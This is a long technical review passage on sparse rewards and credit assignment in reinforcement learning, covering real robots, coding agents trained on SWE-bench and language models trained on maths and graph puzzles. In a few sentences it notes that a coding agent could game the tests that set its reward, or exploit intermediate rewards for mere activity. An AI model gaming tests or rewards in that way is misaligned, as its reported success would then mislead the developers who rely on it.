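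In the minimum-time task, none of these limits changes the goal, because the episode continues until the arm reaches the target. Vasan and colleagues therefore treat the time limit as a learner setting to tune, like the batch size. The cup robot's ten-second limit, by contrast, was part of the task, since placing the cup after eleven seconds counted as failure.

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) explains that when the time limit is only a training device, the update after a time-out should still include the estimated value of the state where the agent stopped. If that value were left out under a minimum-time reward, the last step before a time-out would have a target of −1, the same as a step that reaches the goal, and the agent would learn that running out of time is as good as arriving. With the correct update, a simulated one-legged robot trained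 in attempts of 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps.

When the time limit is part of the task, the agent needs to know how much time remains. In one of Pardo and colleagues' examples, a driver gets a reward of 1 for reaching an exit in time and can either wait in a queue or risk overtaking. The right choice depends on the time left, so an agent that can't see it has to use the same mixture of waiting and overtaking throughout.

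More recent experiments support treating resets as part of the learner. In *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search*, Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2026) returned agents to the start at random moments during training. In a grid with a cliff, this sped up learning without changing the agents' final route, whereas changing the discount factor changed which route was best. They also tested a weak car that has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. With a reward of 1 at the top and 0 elsewhere, moderate resetting helped, but very frequent resets stopped the car from building up speed. With a reward of −1 per step, resetting made little difference. Zhou and colleagues explain that the penalty gave the agent something to learn from at every step, so finding the goal was no longer the main obstacle. Tuning the resets may therefore matter less on some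 minimum-time tasks than it did on Reacher.

### Learning from camera images on real robots

Vasan and colleagues then used the hit count to set up tasks on four real robots. Each robot learned from scratch using camera images, and received a reward of −1 per step until the target filled enough of the picture.

| Robot | Target and share of the image it had to fill | Time limit | Average hits in 20,000 steps | Training steps |
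|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franka arm | bean bag, 12% | 3, 6 or 30 s | 12.6, 13.0 or 7.8 | 60,000 |
| UR5 arm | red shape on a screen, 1.5% | 6 s | 14.4 | 100,000 |
| Create wheeled robot | green sticky note, 20% | 15 s | 18.8 | 100,000 |
| Vector toy robot | charger symbol, about 25% | 30 s | 11.0 | 160,000 |

Counting the initial hits took between 13 and 33 minutes per robot. All four robots then learned their tasks, with five training runs each. Vasan and colleagues report a training time of two to three hours. In their breakdown, which excludes resets and battery charging, three robots needed at most 75 minutes of movement. Vector, which acted only ten times a second, needed 4.4 hours.

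Policies were also trained on the two arms with a dense reward for keeping the target large and central in the image. The minimum-time policies stayed on target longer than the dense-reward policies but were only marginally faster, whereas the difference in speed had been large in the simulated Reacher tasks.

The sparse reward suited these tasks because each took a few seconds and random movement sometimes solved it. The designers could also make success more likely by choosing how much of the image the target had to fill and how long an attempt lasted. Random movement would almost never fold a shirt or make a coffee, so counting its successes on those tasks would predict that training would fail.

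A minimum-time reward can work on such tasks if the robot starts with some skill. π*0.6 (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) gave robots −1 per step and a large extra penalty for failure, so that they couldn't raise their total reward by failing early. The robots started from a pretrained policy and demonstrations, and people corrected some of their mistakes. On the hardest tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso, the full training method more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

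### Where later results agree and disagree

In other studies, dense rewards also usually trained agents faster, but it was less clear which reward gave the better final policy. In *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent learned to turn a crystal to a target orientation. With a reward of −1 per step and 100 at the goal, it learned more slowly than with a dense reward but ended up equally good. *RoboBallet* (2025) reports that a sparse reward with hindsight relabelling did about as well as a well-tuned dense reward when several robots had to reach targets together.

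Sometimes a dense reward works better, even on reaching tasks. *Intention-Conditioned Flow Occupancy Models* (2025) retested an existing algorithm on two robot-arm reaching tasks where it had done much worse than a new one. Giving the existing algorithm a distance reward made the gap 3.6 times smaller, although the final test still used the original sparse reward. In *Refined Policy Distillation* (2025), PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, learned some manipulation tasks with dense rewards but failed on the same tasks with sparse ones.

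Some researchers change the reward during training, but disagree about the order. *AtomicRL* (2026) found that dense rewards helped a robot policy while successes were rare, but later diluted the reward for finishing and encouraged local gains. It therefore gradually reduces the dense reward's weight during training. *From Sparse to Dense* (2025) starts agents in a maze with the sparse reward and switches to a dense one 30 per cent of the way through training. These agents reached their goals faster than those that had the dense reward throughout. The results may differ because the maze agents could explore usefully before the dense reward began to steer them, whereas the robot policy needed guidance to succeed at all.

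Changing other parts of training can matter more than changing the reward. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the range of starting positions did more for learning than reward shaping. In drone racing experiments by Pasumarti and colleagues, the dense reward produced faster laps than the sparse one when each drone trained alone. They also kept the sparse reward but trained two drones against each other, with more reward for the one in front. Against a drone trained alone on the dense reward, a drone trained this way won all 50 races on the clear figure-eight track and 42 of 50 on the clear complex track.

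## Coding agents judged only at the end: finding the step that earned the reward

A coding agent, a language model that can run commands on a computer, may work for hours before it receives a single reward of 1 or 0, whereas the robots in the reaching tasks usually finished within seconds. Even if the agent sometimes succeeds, the learning algorithm still has to determine which of the agent's actions led to success.

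*Sandman* (2026) describes a typical arrangement. The agent receives a bug report and a copy of the project's code in a sandbox (an isolated computer environment). It searches files, edits code and runs programs over many turns. When it stops, the training program copies the agent's changes into a fresh sandbox and runs the project's tests, which determine the reward. Unless the agent games the tests, this reward accurately reflects whether it fixed the bug. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, cites one setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per attempt.

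### One decisive action among a hundred

As with the robots, GRPO gives every action in an attempt the same credit, based on how the attempt's reward compares with its group's average. Suppose two of eight attempts pass the tests. Before any rescaling, every action in those two attempts gets +0.75 and every action in the other six gets −0.25. A pointless directory listing in a successful attempt gets as much credit as the edit that fixed the bug. In a failed attempt, the agent may have found the right file and understood the bug before making one bad edit, but those earlier steps get the same penalty as the edit.

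Over enough attempts this evens out, because irrelevant actions are as common in failures as in successes. To see how many attempts that takes, suppose an agent makes 100 choices, each between two equally likely options. Ninety-nine of the choices have no effect. On the other, the right option gives a 10 per cent chance of success and the wrong one always fails, so the overall success rate is 5 per cent.

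Someone with a record of every attempt could find the decisive choice by elimination, since the agent must have made it the same way in every success. The first success rules out nothing, and each later one rules out about half of the remaining irrelevant choices. After 11 successes, which take 220 attempts on average, there is a 91 per cent chance that only the decisive choice is left.

Finding the decisive choice takes more attempts if the wrong option sometimes succeeds. Suppose the right option succeeds 60 per cent of the time and the wrong one 40 per cent. After 100 attempts, the success rates of the two options should differ by about 20 percentage points, but the largest chance difference among the other 99 choices will typically be about 27. It takes roughly 500 attempts for the decisive choice to show the largest difference more than nine times in ten.

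A policy-gradient learner keeps no such list. It adjusts all 100 choices after every batch and relies on the irrelevant adjustments to cancel. For a task with T choices, of which one is necessary and the rest irrelevant, the useful part of the update is as large as the random part when the batch contains about

(T − 1) × (1 − p)/p

attempts, where p is the success rate. With 100 choices and a 5 per cent success rate, that is about 1,900 attempts. At a 25 per cent success rate it is about 300. Long attempts and rare successes therefore multiply each other's cost. A learner can use smaller batches and let the noise cancel over many updates, but then it needs many updates.

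### Why the reward travels back slowly

Temporal-difference learning could in principle distinguish between the actions, but its one-step form, as in the corridor, moves information back by only one action per update. Suppose an agent repeats the same successful sequence of 100 actions. Every estimate starts at 0, and each pass moves it a tenth of the way towards the next action's estimate or, for the last action, towards the reward of 1. After the first pass, only the last action has a positive estimate, of 0.1. The first action's estimate is still less than a billionth of the reward after 500 passes, and it reaches half the reward after about 1,000.

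This is a mild case, because every pass visits the same states. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proves that the number of updates needed to correct one-step estimates can grow exponentially with the delay. Monte Carlo estimation avoids passing the reward back one step at a time, but it brings back the noise from all the irrelevant actions.

Discounting adds another problem because it shrinks distant rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.37 when it is 100 steps away and 0.00004 when it is 1,000 steps away. If the value estimates are off by 0.05, that error is larger than the discounted value of any reward more than 298 steps away. A factor of 0.999 keeps 0.37 of the reward over 1,000 steps, which would be enough if each turn counted as one step. But if each token counts as a step, a reward 131,000 tokens away is worth about 10⁻⁵⁷. Setting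 the factor to 1 removes this problem, but the learner must still work out which steps mattered.

### A stable run that fixed no new bugs

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a case where successes were rare as well as hard to trace. Verma trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 280 bugs from SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from open-source projects. The first run gave a reward of 1 if the tests passed and 0 otherwise. Within about 30 training steps, the model's choices were almost completely predictable and its outputs had shrunk to about four tokens.

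Verma adjusted the training over five more runs, adding limits on how quickly the policy could change and small rewards for intermediate behaviour. The sixth run stayed stable until it ended at step 146, but the model had not learned to fix any new bugs. The average reward was 0.196 at step 16 and 0.181 at the end. Only about 5 per cent of rollouts passed at least one test.

Verma rates the sparse reward as the critical cause, followed by poorly chosen intermediate rewards and the model's limited ability. The difficulty of telling which turn mattered ranks below these, alongside the small number of bugs. This ranking is a judgement, since no run changed only the credit assignment, but the figures support it. The final run allowed at most ten turns per attempt. In the formula above, ten choices contribute a factor of 9, while a 5 per cent success rate contributes a factor of 19. If some of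 those rollouts passed one test but failed others, the true success rate must have been lower than 5 per cent. At 1 per cent, the factor would be 99.

By then the reward was no longer success-only, because agents also earned intermediate rewards for actions such as running commands and changing the code. The highest reward at the end was about 0.37, so the 5 per cent of rollouts that passed a test can have contributed at most 0.02 to the average of 0.181. Roughly nine tenths of the reward came from rollouts that passed no tests. More precise credit assignment would mostly have identified the turns that earned reward for activity.

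Verma also argues, for this particular setup only, that a 14-billion-parameter model cannot fix enough of these bugs for training to get started. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, did train another model of that size with ordinary GRPO and a success-only reward, and its success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset, rose to 36.4 per cent. Untrained agents using the same model had already solved about 23 per cent, and the researchers trained on 3,472 tasks instead of 280. The model and tools may also account for some of the difference, but the result shows that equal credit for every action doesn't by itself prevent learning.

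### Moving the reward without changing the total

RUDDER, the method of Arjona-Medina and colleagues, moves the final reward to the actions that made it more likely. The new reward for an action is

Q(current state, current action) − Q(previous state, previous action),

where Q is the expected final reward under the current policy. An action that raises the expected result gets a positive reward, one that lowers it gets a negative reward, and one that changes nothing gets zero. For a coding agent, a successful attempt might look like this:

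| Action | Expected final reward after it | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the bug report | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Lists the files | 0.05 | 0 |
| Opens the faulty file | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Corrects the faulty line | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Prints the file again | 0.80 | 0 |
| Submits, and the tests pass | 1.00 | 0.20 |

The new rewards add up to 1, the same as the original reward. If the agent had broken another feature after correcting the line, the expected reward might have dropped from 0.80 to 0.10, giving that edit −0.70. When the tests failed, the last action would have received −0.10, bringing the total to 0. The correction would still have earned 0.60, whereas GRPO would have penalised it along with every other action.

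The method requires every policy to have the same expected return under the new rewards as under the old ones. RUDDER meets this equal-return condition by making the total rewards match in every attempt. The condition preserves the whole ranking of policies, so a faithful reward stays faithful after redistribution. An inaccurate redistribution may slow learning, but it doesn't change the ranking. The condition doesn't ensure that the new rewards are useful. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes a later method that spreads the final reward evenly over all steps, which keeps the total but doesn't single out any action.

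Nobody knows Q in advance, so RUDDER uses completed attempts to train an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence and keeps a memory of it. At every step, the LSTM predicts the final result. Each step's reward is the change in that prediction, and a correction at the end makes up for any prediction error. This turns credit assignment into supervised learning, where the network learns which events separate good attempts from bad ones.

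One of RUDDER's test tasks had 20 moves, of which only the first two mattered. The right pair lost 50 points immediately and earned 150 at the end, while any other pair earned 50 immediately. As the delay grew, RUDDER's advantage in learning speed over Q-learning and potential-based shaping grew exponentially. Potential-based shaping adds rewards along the way but leaves the original one at the end, so the learner still has to propagate it back to the early moves. The gains on Atari were more modest. Adding RUDDER to PPO raised the final score on 29 of 52 games and lowered it on 23, with clearer improvements on games with long delays. Arjona-Medina and colleagues warn that the LSTM has trouble with very long sequences and can produce spurious rewards.

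### Estimating each step's value by trying again

The value of a step can also be measured directly, by finishing the task several times from just before it and several times from just after. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, did this for language models solving mathematics problems. From each state s, the current policy generates K fresh continuations, and their average reward is the value estimate:

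V(s) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_K)/K.

The advantage of a step is then its immediate reward plus the value after it minus the value before it. Every step except the last has an immediate reward of 0. If two of nine continuations succeed from before a step and seven of nine succeed from after it, the step's advantage is 7/9 − 2/9, or about 0.56. The algorithm applies that advantage to every token in the step. It uses the continuations only to estimate values and does not train on them.

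Standard PPO gets its value estimates from a second neural network. When Kazemnejad and colleagues compared those estimates with the average results of 256 continuations, the network did little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps. They also found that most steps barely changed the probability of a correct answer, so a method that credits every step equally gives most of its credit to steps that made little difference.

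The drawback is the extra computation. With nine continuations per state, a ten-step solution needs 90 continuations, which take about as much generation as 50 full solutions because later continuations are shorter. Each training iteration took up to twice as long as PPO's for a 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long for a 1.1-billion-parameter one. Because the estimates were better, the larger model still matched PPO's best accuracy in about two thirds of the time, and the smaller one in a third.

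The same procedure would take far more computation for a coding agent. Nine continuations from every turn of a 100-turn attempt would amount to about 450 extra full attempts. In mathematics, the model can resume from the partial solution alone, but a coding agent has changed files, installed packages and perhaps created a database, so the procedure would also have to restore the computer. *Returning to Development States* (2026) compared ways of resuming a task whose progress was stored in a database outside the project's version control. Agents that resumed from a full snapshot of the machine succeeded in four of five attempts, while agents given only the source code failed all five.

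### Controlled comparisons on coding tasks

Recent methods for coding agents reduce the cost by branching at only a few points. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Branching Policy Optimization*, restart several attempts from the same saved state and compare them only with each other. This removes the differences in luck from before that state. The variance of the final reward splits into two parts:

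variance of R = average variance of R after the state + variance of V(state).

Comparing attempts that branch from the same state removes the variance caused by earlier steps. Suppose half of all attempts find the faulty file and then succeed 40 per cent of the time, while the rest always fail. The overall variance is 0.16, and branching after the search removes the 0.04 that comes from whether the agent found the file, a quarter of the total. He et al. report success rates 3.6 to 6.1 percentage points higher than GRPO and a related method with the same computing budget, on shopping, household and coding tasks.

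Li and colleagues' method, Counterfactual Rollout Replay, changes one action at a time. From an attempt, it selects up to four turns where the model was uncertain, favouring turns that edited files. It restores the sandbox to each of those points, makes the agent choose a different action, and lets it continue to the end. The original action's advantage is the original attempt's reward minus the new attempt's reward, so it is 1, 0 or −1. All other actions keep their usual GRPO credit.

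With the same hardware and training time, this reached 41.7 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, against 36.7 per cent for GRPO. Because the method spent part of its time on branches, it completed only 24,000 ordinary attempts while GRPO completed 37,824. To check whether the improvement came from better credit or just from finding better solutions, Li and colleagues ran a smaller comparison with 48 GPU-hours for each method:

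| Use of the extra branches | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No branches (GRPO) | 33.3% |
| Train on a branch if it beats the original attempt | 34.4% |
| Use branches to assign credit | 36.2% |

Using the branches to assign credit helped more than using them as extra solutions. But the method's advantage over GRPO depends on snapshots using few resources. In a single-run test where restoring and replaying took four times the resources, the method scored 33.2 per cent and GRPO 33.4.

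In *SWE-MILE*, Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report a similar improvement for much longer attempts, averaging around 80 to 115 turns. Their method reruns the tests in a second sandbox whenever the agent changes the code. An edit gains credit if it makes a failing test pass and loses credit if it breaks a passing one. The agent also earns a little credit for opening relevant files. As in potential-based shaping, the reward is the change in a score, so opening the same file repeatedly earns nothing extra. Some of the credit also passes back to earlier actions.

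| Training | Success rate on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| None | 53.6% |
| GRPO | 58.2% |
| Cui and colleagues' method without milestone credit | 59.4% |
| Full method | 63.8% |

The 4.4-point difference between the last two rows comes partly from information that milestone credit adds, not just from assigning the final reward more accurately. This information includes which tests passed partway through and, for some tasks, a list of relevant files taken from the human-written solution.

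### When every attempt fails

RUDDER, VinePPO and Counterfactual Rollout Replay all measure differences in the final result, so they have nothing to measure if every attempt fails.

They also work poorly when success is possible but very rare. Suppose a step raises the chance of success from one in 1,000 to one in 100. With nine continuations from before the step and nine from after it, all 18 fail about 90 per cent of the time, in which case the step gets no credit. The coding agents in the comparisons by Li and Cui's teams all started with much higher success rates, at about 23 and 54 per cent.

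Milestone credit can still work when every attempt fails, provided some attempts pass more tests than others. Verma's intermediate rewards also gave the learner a training signal without full successes, but they mostly measured activity. Such rewards help only if they reflect progress towards a fix, and an agent may find ways to exploit them.

Saved states can also help an agent reach its first success, as they did in Montezuma's Revenge. *SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to coding agents. For each task, the agent makes two attempts from scratch and three restarts from each. If both original attempts fail, the agent reads the details of the failed tests, chooses where to resume, and writes a new first action for each restart. It then trains on the resulting attempts without seeing those details, so it learns to make the corrections unaided.

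| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard | 62.7% | 74.5% | 84.3% |
| DeepSWE | 37.2% | 33.6% | 40.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 49.4% | 39.3% | 64.0% |

GRPO made the model worse on two of the three benchmarks, while SPROUT improved it on all three and took 39.5 per cent less time per training step. How the agent chooses its restart points probably matters a great deal. In *Returning to Development States*, branching from promising-looking snapshots solved fewer tasks than starting over with the same token budget, partly because some of those snapshots were misleading. SPROUT chooses its restart points using details about failed tests that a reward of 0 doesn't include.

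## Language models that never sample a correct answer

Developers often train language models on maths problems in much the same way as coding agents, except that the model only has to write out its reasoning and a final answer. A program gives a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Developers usually use GRPO, the algorithm behind several of the robot and coding results, or a close variant. GRPO learns from differences in reward between answers to the same question, so the model learns nothing from a question it always gets wrong.

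### Groups of answers that all score the same

For each question, the model writes a group of G answers. As with the robots' attempts, GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If one answer in eight is right, it gets about +2.65 and each wrong one gets about −0.38, so a rare success has a strong effect.

If all eight answers to a question are wrong, every reward equals the group average, so the gradient for that question is zero, even if some of the reasoning was good. The same happens if all eight are right, and researchers often call both kinds of group "dead".

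Suppose each answer is right with probability p, independently of the others. All G are right with probability p^G and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)^G, so

chance of a useful group = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

| Success rate p | Useful groups when G = 8 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99.2% |
| 20% | 83.2% |
| 10% | 57.0% |
| 5% | 33.7% |
| 1% | 7.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% |

When the success rate p is small, the chance that a group of G answers contains a correct one is roughly G × p. At a success rate of 0.1 per cent, increasing the group size from 8 to 64 raises this chance from about 0.8 to about 6 per cent but takes eight times the computation. With either group size, the model writes about a thousand answers for each correct one.

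### How common dead groups are

Three recent studies measured this, all with groups of four. *SpeechGym* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a voice agent to handle customer-service requests. *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (Singh, Sredharan and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model on Python exercises from the MBPP benchmark. *Hints, Critics, and Teachers* (Fu, 2026) used maths problems with pictures, chosen because the model rarely solved them.

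| Model | Task | Dead groups |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B | customer service by voice | 84% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 200 Python exercises | 74% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 20,830 visual maths problems | 85–97% at the start of training |

An average success rate can hide the problem. On the Python exercises, 17 per cent of all answers were right, but the successes were bunched together, and the model received almost no reward for the first 600 or so training steps. If the 17 per cent rate had applied to every exercise throughout training, only about 48 per cent of groups would have been dead.

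Somewhat stronger models also fail on many training problems. *GHPO* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed 52 per cent of a set of about 900,000 competition problems. In *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-4B-Instruct had 32 attempts at each problem in another widely used set and failed every attempt on more than half of the problems.

However, some apparent failures come from the scoring. Before choosing hard problems, Fu tested the untrained visual model on 52,964 problems. The training reward required an answer in the form "Answer: X" and accepted 3.5 per cent of the outputs. When Fu rescored the outputs for meaning, 43.4 per cent were right. The strict check had rejected about eleven in twelve correct answers, so choosing hard problems by that score would mostly have collected formatting failures. A few examples of the format or a more lenient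 checker can fix formatting failures, but neither will help a model that can't do the maths.

The same mistake can distort results after training. One of Fu's trained models scored 6.9 per cent on a test set because the scoring script couldn't parse answers like "Final answer: A. 5." A judge that read the full outputs gave it 15.7 per cent. Qu and colleagues warn that a tight length limit can also make a problem look harder than it is by cutting off answers that would have been right.

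Scoring can also err in the other direction. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) points out that when there are few possible answers, a model with enough attempts will eventually get some right by accident. On a four-option question, eight random guesses include at least one correct answer 90 per cent of the time. The group then produces a gradient, but that gradient reinforces a lucky guess.

### A puzzle on which four methods scored zero

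Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, looked for methods that help when a model never succeeds. They used a puzzle that requires no outside knowledge. The prompt lists the connections in a star-shaped graph, in which several branches lead out from a central node. The model has to write the path from the centre to a given endpoint as a list of nodes, such as 4, 2, 7. It gets a reward of 1 if the whole path is right and 0 otherwise.

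In the hard version, the centre has ten branches of length ten. A model that could follow a branch without mistakes but chose one at random would be right one time in ten. The model in the experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, was never right, so it must also have been making mistakes along the branches. Prakash and Buvanesh tried four training methods:

- Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.
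- VinePPO, which judges a step by finishing the answer several times from before it and from after it.
- Progress rewards, which judge steps in a similar way but have another policy, called the prover, finish the answers.
- Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning, which trains the model to get at least one of N answers right, in the hope of making its answers more varied.

All four methods ended with a success rate of zero, even though Prakash and Buvanesh ran VinePPO and progress rewards about five times as long to allow for their slower training steps, which each took about five times as long. They also checked their implementations on graphs with three branches of length three, which the model solved about 20 per cent of the time before training. All four methods learned that task, and VinePPO needed fewer training steps than Dr. GRPO.

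Dr. GRPO was bound to fail on the large graphs. VinePPO and progress rewards are meant to give the model a denser signal, but both calculate a step's score from final results. When every continuation fails, even correctly following the first five nodes of the right branch scores 0 − 0 = 0. Generating more continuations for VinePPO didn't help. The original prover for progress rewards was the best of four attempts by the starting model, so it never succeeded either.

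Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning failed for a different reason. It penalises wrong answers more heavily when failure is more likely, and because failure was almost certain, the penalties grew so large that the model ended up repeating the same characters. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model prevented this, but the model still didn't learn. Qu and colleagues had similar trouble with real maths problems, where a model trained for at least one success in k attempts solved fewer hard problems than one trained the ordinary way. Rewarding less predictable word choices made the model's output more and more random and didn't help it solve more problems.

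Prakash and Buvanesh then tried two stronger provers. The first, trained on graphs with five branches of length five, solved about 65 per cent of the large graphs. The second, trained on both sizes, solved about 85 per cent. Roughly half of the step scores were now nonzero with the first prover, and 60 per cent with the second. But the model still never solved a large graph, and its answers often degenerated into repeated characters or words that filled the available space.

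Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the provers were too different from the model. A prover may finish from a position where the model would fail, so a step that helps the prover may not help the model. The experiment shows that a nonzero signal can be useless to a particular learner. It also suggests the simpler solution of training only on smaller graphs, because the 65 per cent prover had learned to solve most large graphs that way, with an ordinary success-only reward.

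### Why medium graphs helped and tiny ones didn't

Prakash and Buvanesh went back to Dr. GRPO and the success-only reward and changed only the training problems. They mixed the large graphs with equal numbers of smaller ones:

| Smaller graphs in the mixture | Did the model learn the large graphs? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| Two branches of length five | No |
| Five branches of length two | No |
| Five branches of length five | Yes |
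| All three kinds | Yes |

When the easy graphs had only two branches, the model often learned to check two branches and then answer, even when the graph had ten. When their branches had length two, it could look the answer up directly in the list of connections without following a branch or turning back. In both cases the average training reward levelled off around 0.5, because the model solved only the easy half of the mixture.

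Graphs with five branches of length five were small enough for the model to solve sometimes, but they required the same procedure as the large ones. The model had to follow a branch to the end, go back if the endpoint was wrong, and try the next branch. Once it could do that, it sometimes solved a large graph by chance, so the original reward could then train it.

It is hard to know in advance which problems will help a model learn the right procedure. Adding all three kinds made choosing unnecessary, because the tiny graphs did no harm when the medium ones were included. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one small model on one artificial puzzle. The method also requires some related problems that the model can already solve.

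### Why distance from the answer matters

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for a simpler puzzle. The model receives two separate chains of n nodes and a starting node on one of them. It writes one node at a time until it reaches the end of either chain, and gets a reward of 1 if that chain contains the starting node.

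Because there are only two possible endings, even a poor model is right about half the time, so there are few dead groups. The reward can still be almost useless. At each step, the untrained model has some chance of jumping to a distant node or to the other chain. If it starts far from the end, it will almost certainly jump at least once, and after that it is equally likely to finish on either chain. Making it slightly more likely to step forward therefore hardly changes its chance of being right. If it starts two nodes from the end, it may well arrive before it jumps, so stepping forward more often noticeably increases the reward.

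Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that if a fixed share of the training questions start within a fixed distance of the end of the chain, the training time needed to reach a given accuracy grows at most as n², and the model learns to step forward from any starting point. If every question starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, the model's behaviour barely changes for a time that grows exponentially with n. The proofs assume a simplified one-layer network, exact gradients and a starting model that already slightly prefers stepping forward to stepping back.

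They then trained a normal language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on systems of equations that needed different amounts of reasoning. They tested it on problems at level 15:

| Training problems | Success rate at level 15 |
|---|---|
| Level 15 only | 52.9% |
| Levels 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| Levels 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

A model never trained above level 10 did far better at level 15 than one trained only on level 15. Training only on very simple problems didn't work, which matches the result with the tiny star graphs.

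Adding easier problems can also limit how much a model improves on hard ones. Qu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 256 hard maths problems, either alone or mixed with 256 that it already solved about 30 per cent of the time. With the mixture, the model improved faster on the hard problems at first, but levelled off at a lower score than when it trained on the hard problems alone. Adding still easier problems, which it solved about 60 per cent of the time, made the final result worse.

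They call this ray interference. Nearly all the useful groups come from the easy problems, so the updates mostly improve the model on those, sometimes at the expense of the hard ones. In the failed star-graph mixtures, the model also solved only the easy half. The results probably differ because a medium star graph requires the same procedure as a large one, while two competition problems may have little in common. In an experiment with one easy and one hard problem, Qu and colleagues found less interference when the two were closely related, but the model still learned the hard one slowly.

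### Showing the model part of the solution

Instead of adding easier problems, developers can make the hard ones easier. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this example: find the sum of all bases b greater than 9 in which 17 divides 97. In base b, the two numbers are b + 7 and 9b + 7. Since

9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56,

b + 7 must divide 56. It must also be greater than 16, so it is 28 or 56, which makes b either 21 or 49, and the answer is 70. A model might fail this problem on every attempt but solve it after a hint to write both numbers in terms of b and subtract nine times the smaller from the larger. The reward is still 1 for the right answer and 0 for anything else, and the model gets no hints after training.

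Hinting methods differ in what they reveal and when. GHPO shows the opening of a reference solution only if every attempt in a group has failed, and raised results by about 5 per cent on average across six maths benchmarks. In *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a second model reads a failed attempt and the reference solution, then writes a hint, with a penalty for giving away the answer. *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) includes a version that reveals more and more of the solution, until the model only has to check it. Large developers also use hints. The *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes showing partial solutions because in some groups every attempt scores zero, and revealing less as the model improves.

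Fu's experiments suggest that hints help on hard problems but may not be needed on easier ones. Showing the untrained model half of a reference solution raised its accuracy on the hard visual problems from 7.2 to 34.4 per cent. If those rates applied to every problem, the share of useful groups of four would rise from about 26 to 80 per cent. Fu then trained with hints on 95 per cent of attempts, reduced that to 5 per cent over 300 steps, and finished without hints. On 800 unseen hard problems, the models trained this way scored 51 to 52 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for ordinary GRPO. Each method had only one training run, but a ten-point difference is well above the variation Fu had previously seen between runs. In Fu's earlier experiments on easier problems, dead groups fell from about 77 to 30 per cent without hints, and adding hints gave no clear benefit.

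Hints reveal part of a solution, so if nobody has written one, the model may be able to find it through repeated sampling. In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) sampled answers from the starting model until they had one correct solution to each hard problem. At a success rate of one in 1,000, that takes about 1,000 attempts, but the solution can then be used for the rest of training. They trained the model to continue from several points in each solution, as well as to solve the original problem. The success rate typically stayed near zero until the revealed part included the key idea, such as a particular lemma, and then jumped.

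This method reached the same training reward with half the computation of the best alternative, imitating the solutions first and then using reinforcement learning, even when the computation used to find the solutions is counted. Its final accuracy on the original training problems was more than three times as high. Like the Montezuma's Revenge agent that started next to the key, the model can learn the end of a solution before it has to find the beginning.

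Setlur and colleagues prove that adding the shortened problems doesn't change which policies are best on the original ones, provided the solutions are correct and the model can produce them. This is because a policy that always writes those solutions earns the maximum reward on both. In practice, training only on shortened problems also improved performance on the original ones. A language model uses the same parameters throughout a solution, so what it learns from a later part can help it start one. This couldn't happen in the corridor, where each step had its own parameters.

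### Partial credit for a voice agent

An alternative is to keep the same problems and reward parts of the work whether or not the whole attempt succeeds, as milestone credit does for coding agents.

The agent in *SpeechGym* talks to a simulated customer and uses software tools to look up and change records, such as a flight booking. It succeeds only if every condition holds, which may include correct database entries and giving the customer the right information. A single misheard character in an order number can make an attempt fail. Before training, the agent misheard such details in 32 per cent of spoken attempts, while the equivalent error occurred in 2 per cent of text attempts.

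Fan and colleagues kept the success reward and added 0.1 for each tool call that worked and −0.1 for each that failed. Four unsuccessful attempts might then score 0.30, −0.10, 0.20 and 0.10 instead of 0 each. The average is 0.125, so GRPO reinforces the first and third attempts and discourages the others. The share of useful groups rose from 16 to 99.6 per cent.

After training, the agent's success rate on a separately built voice benchmark rose from 24 to 53 per cent. It also learned to ask customers to spell their names, although no part of the reward was specifically for this. Fan and colleagues compare this agent with the untrained one, not with one trained on the success reward alone, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from partial credit.

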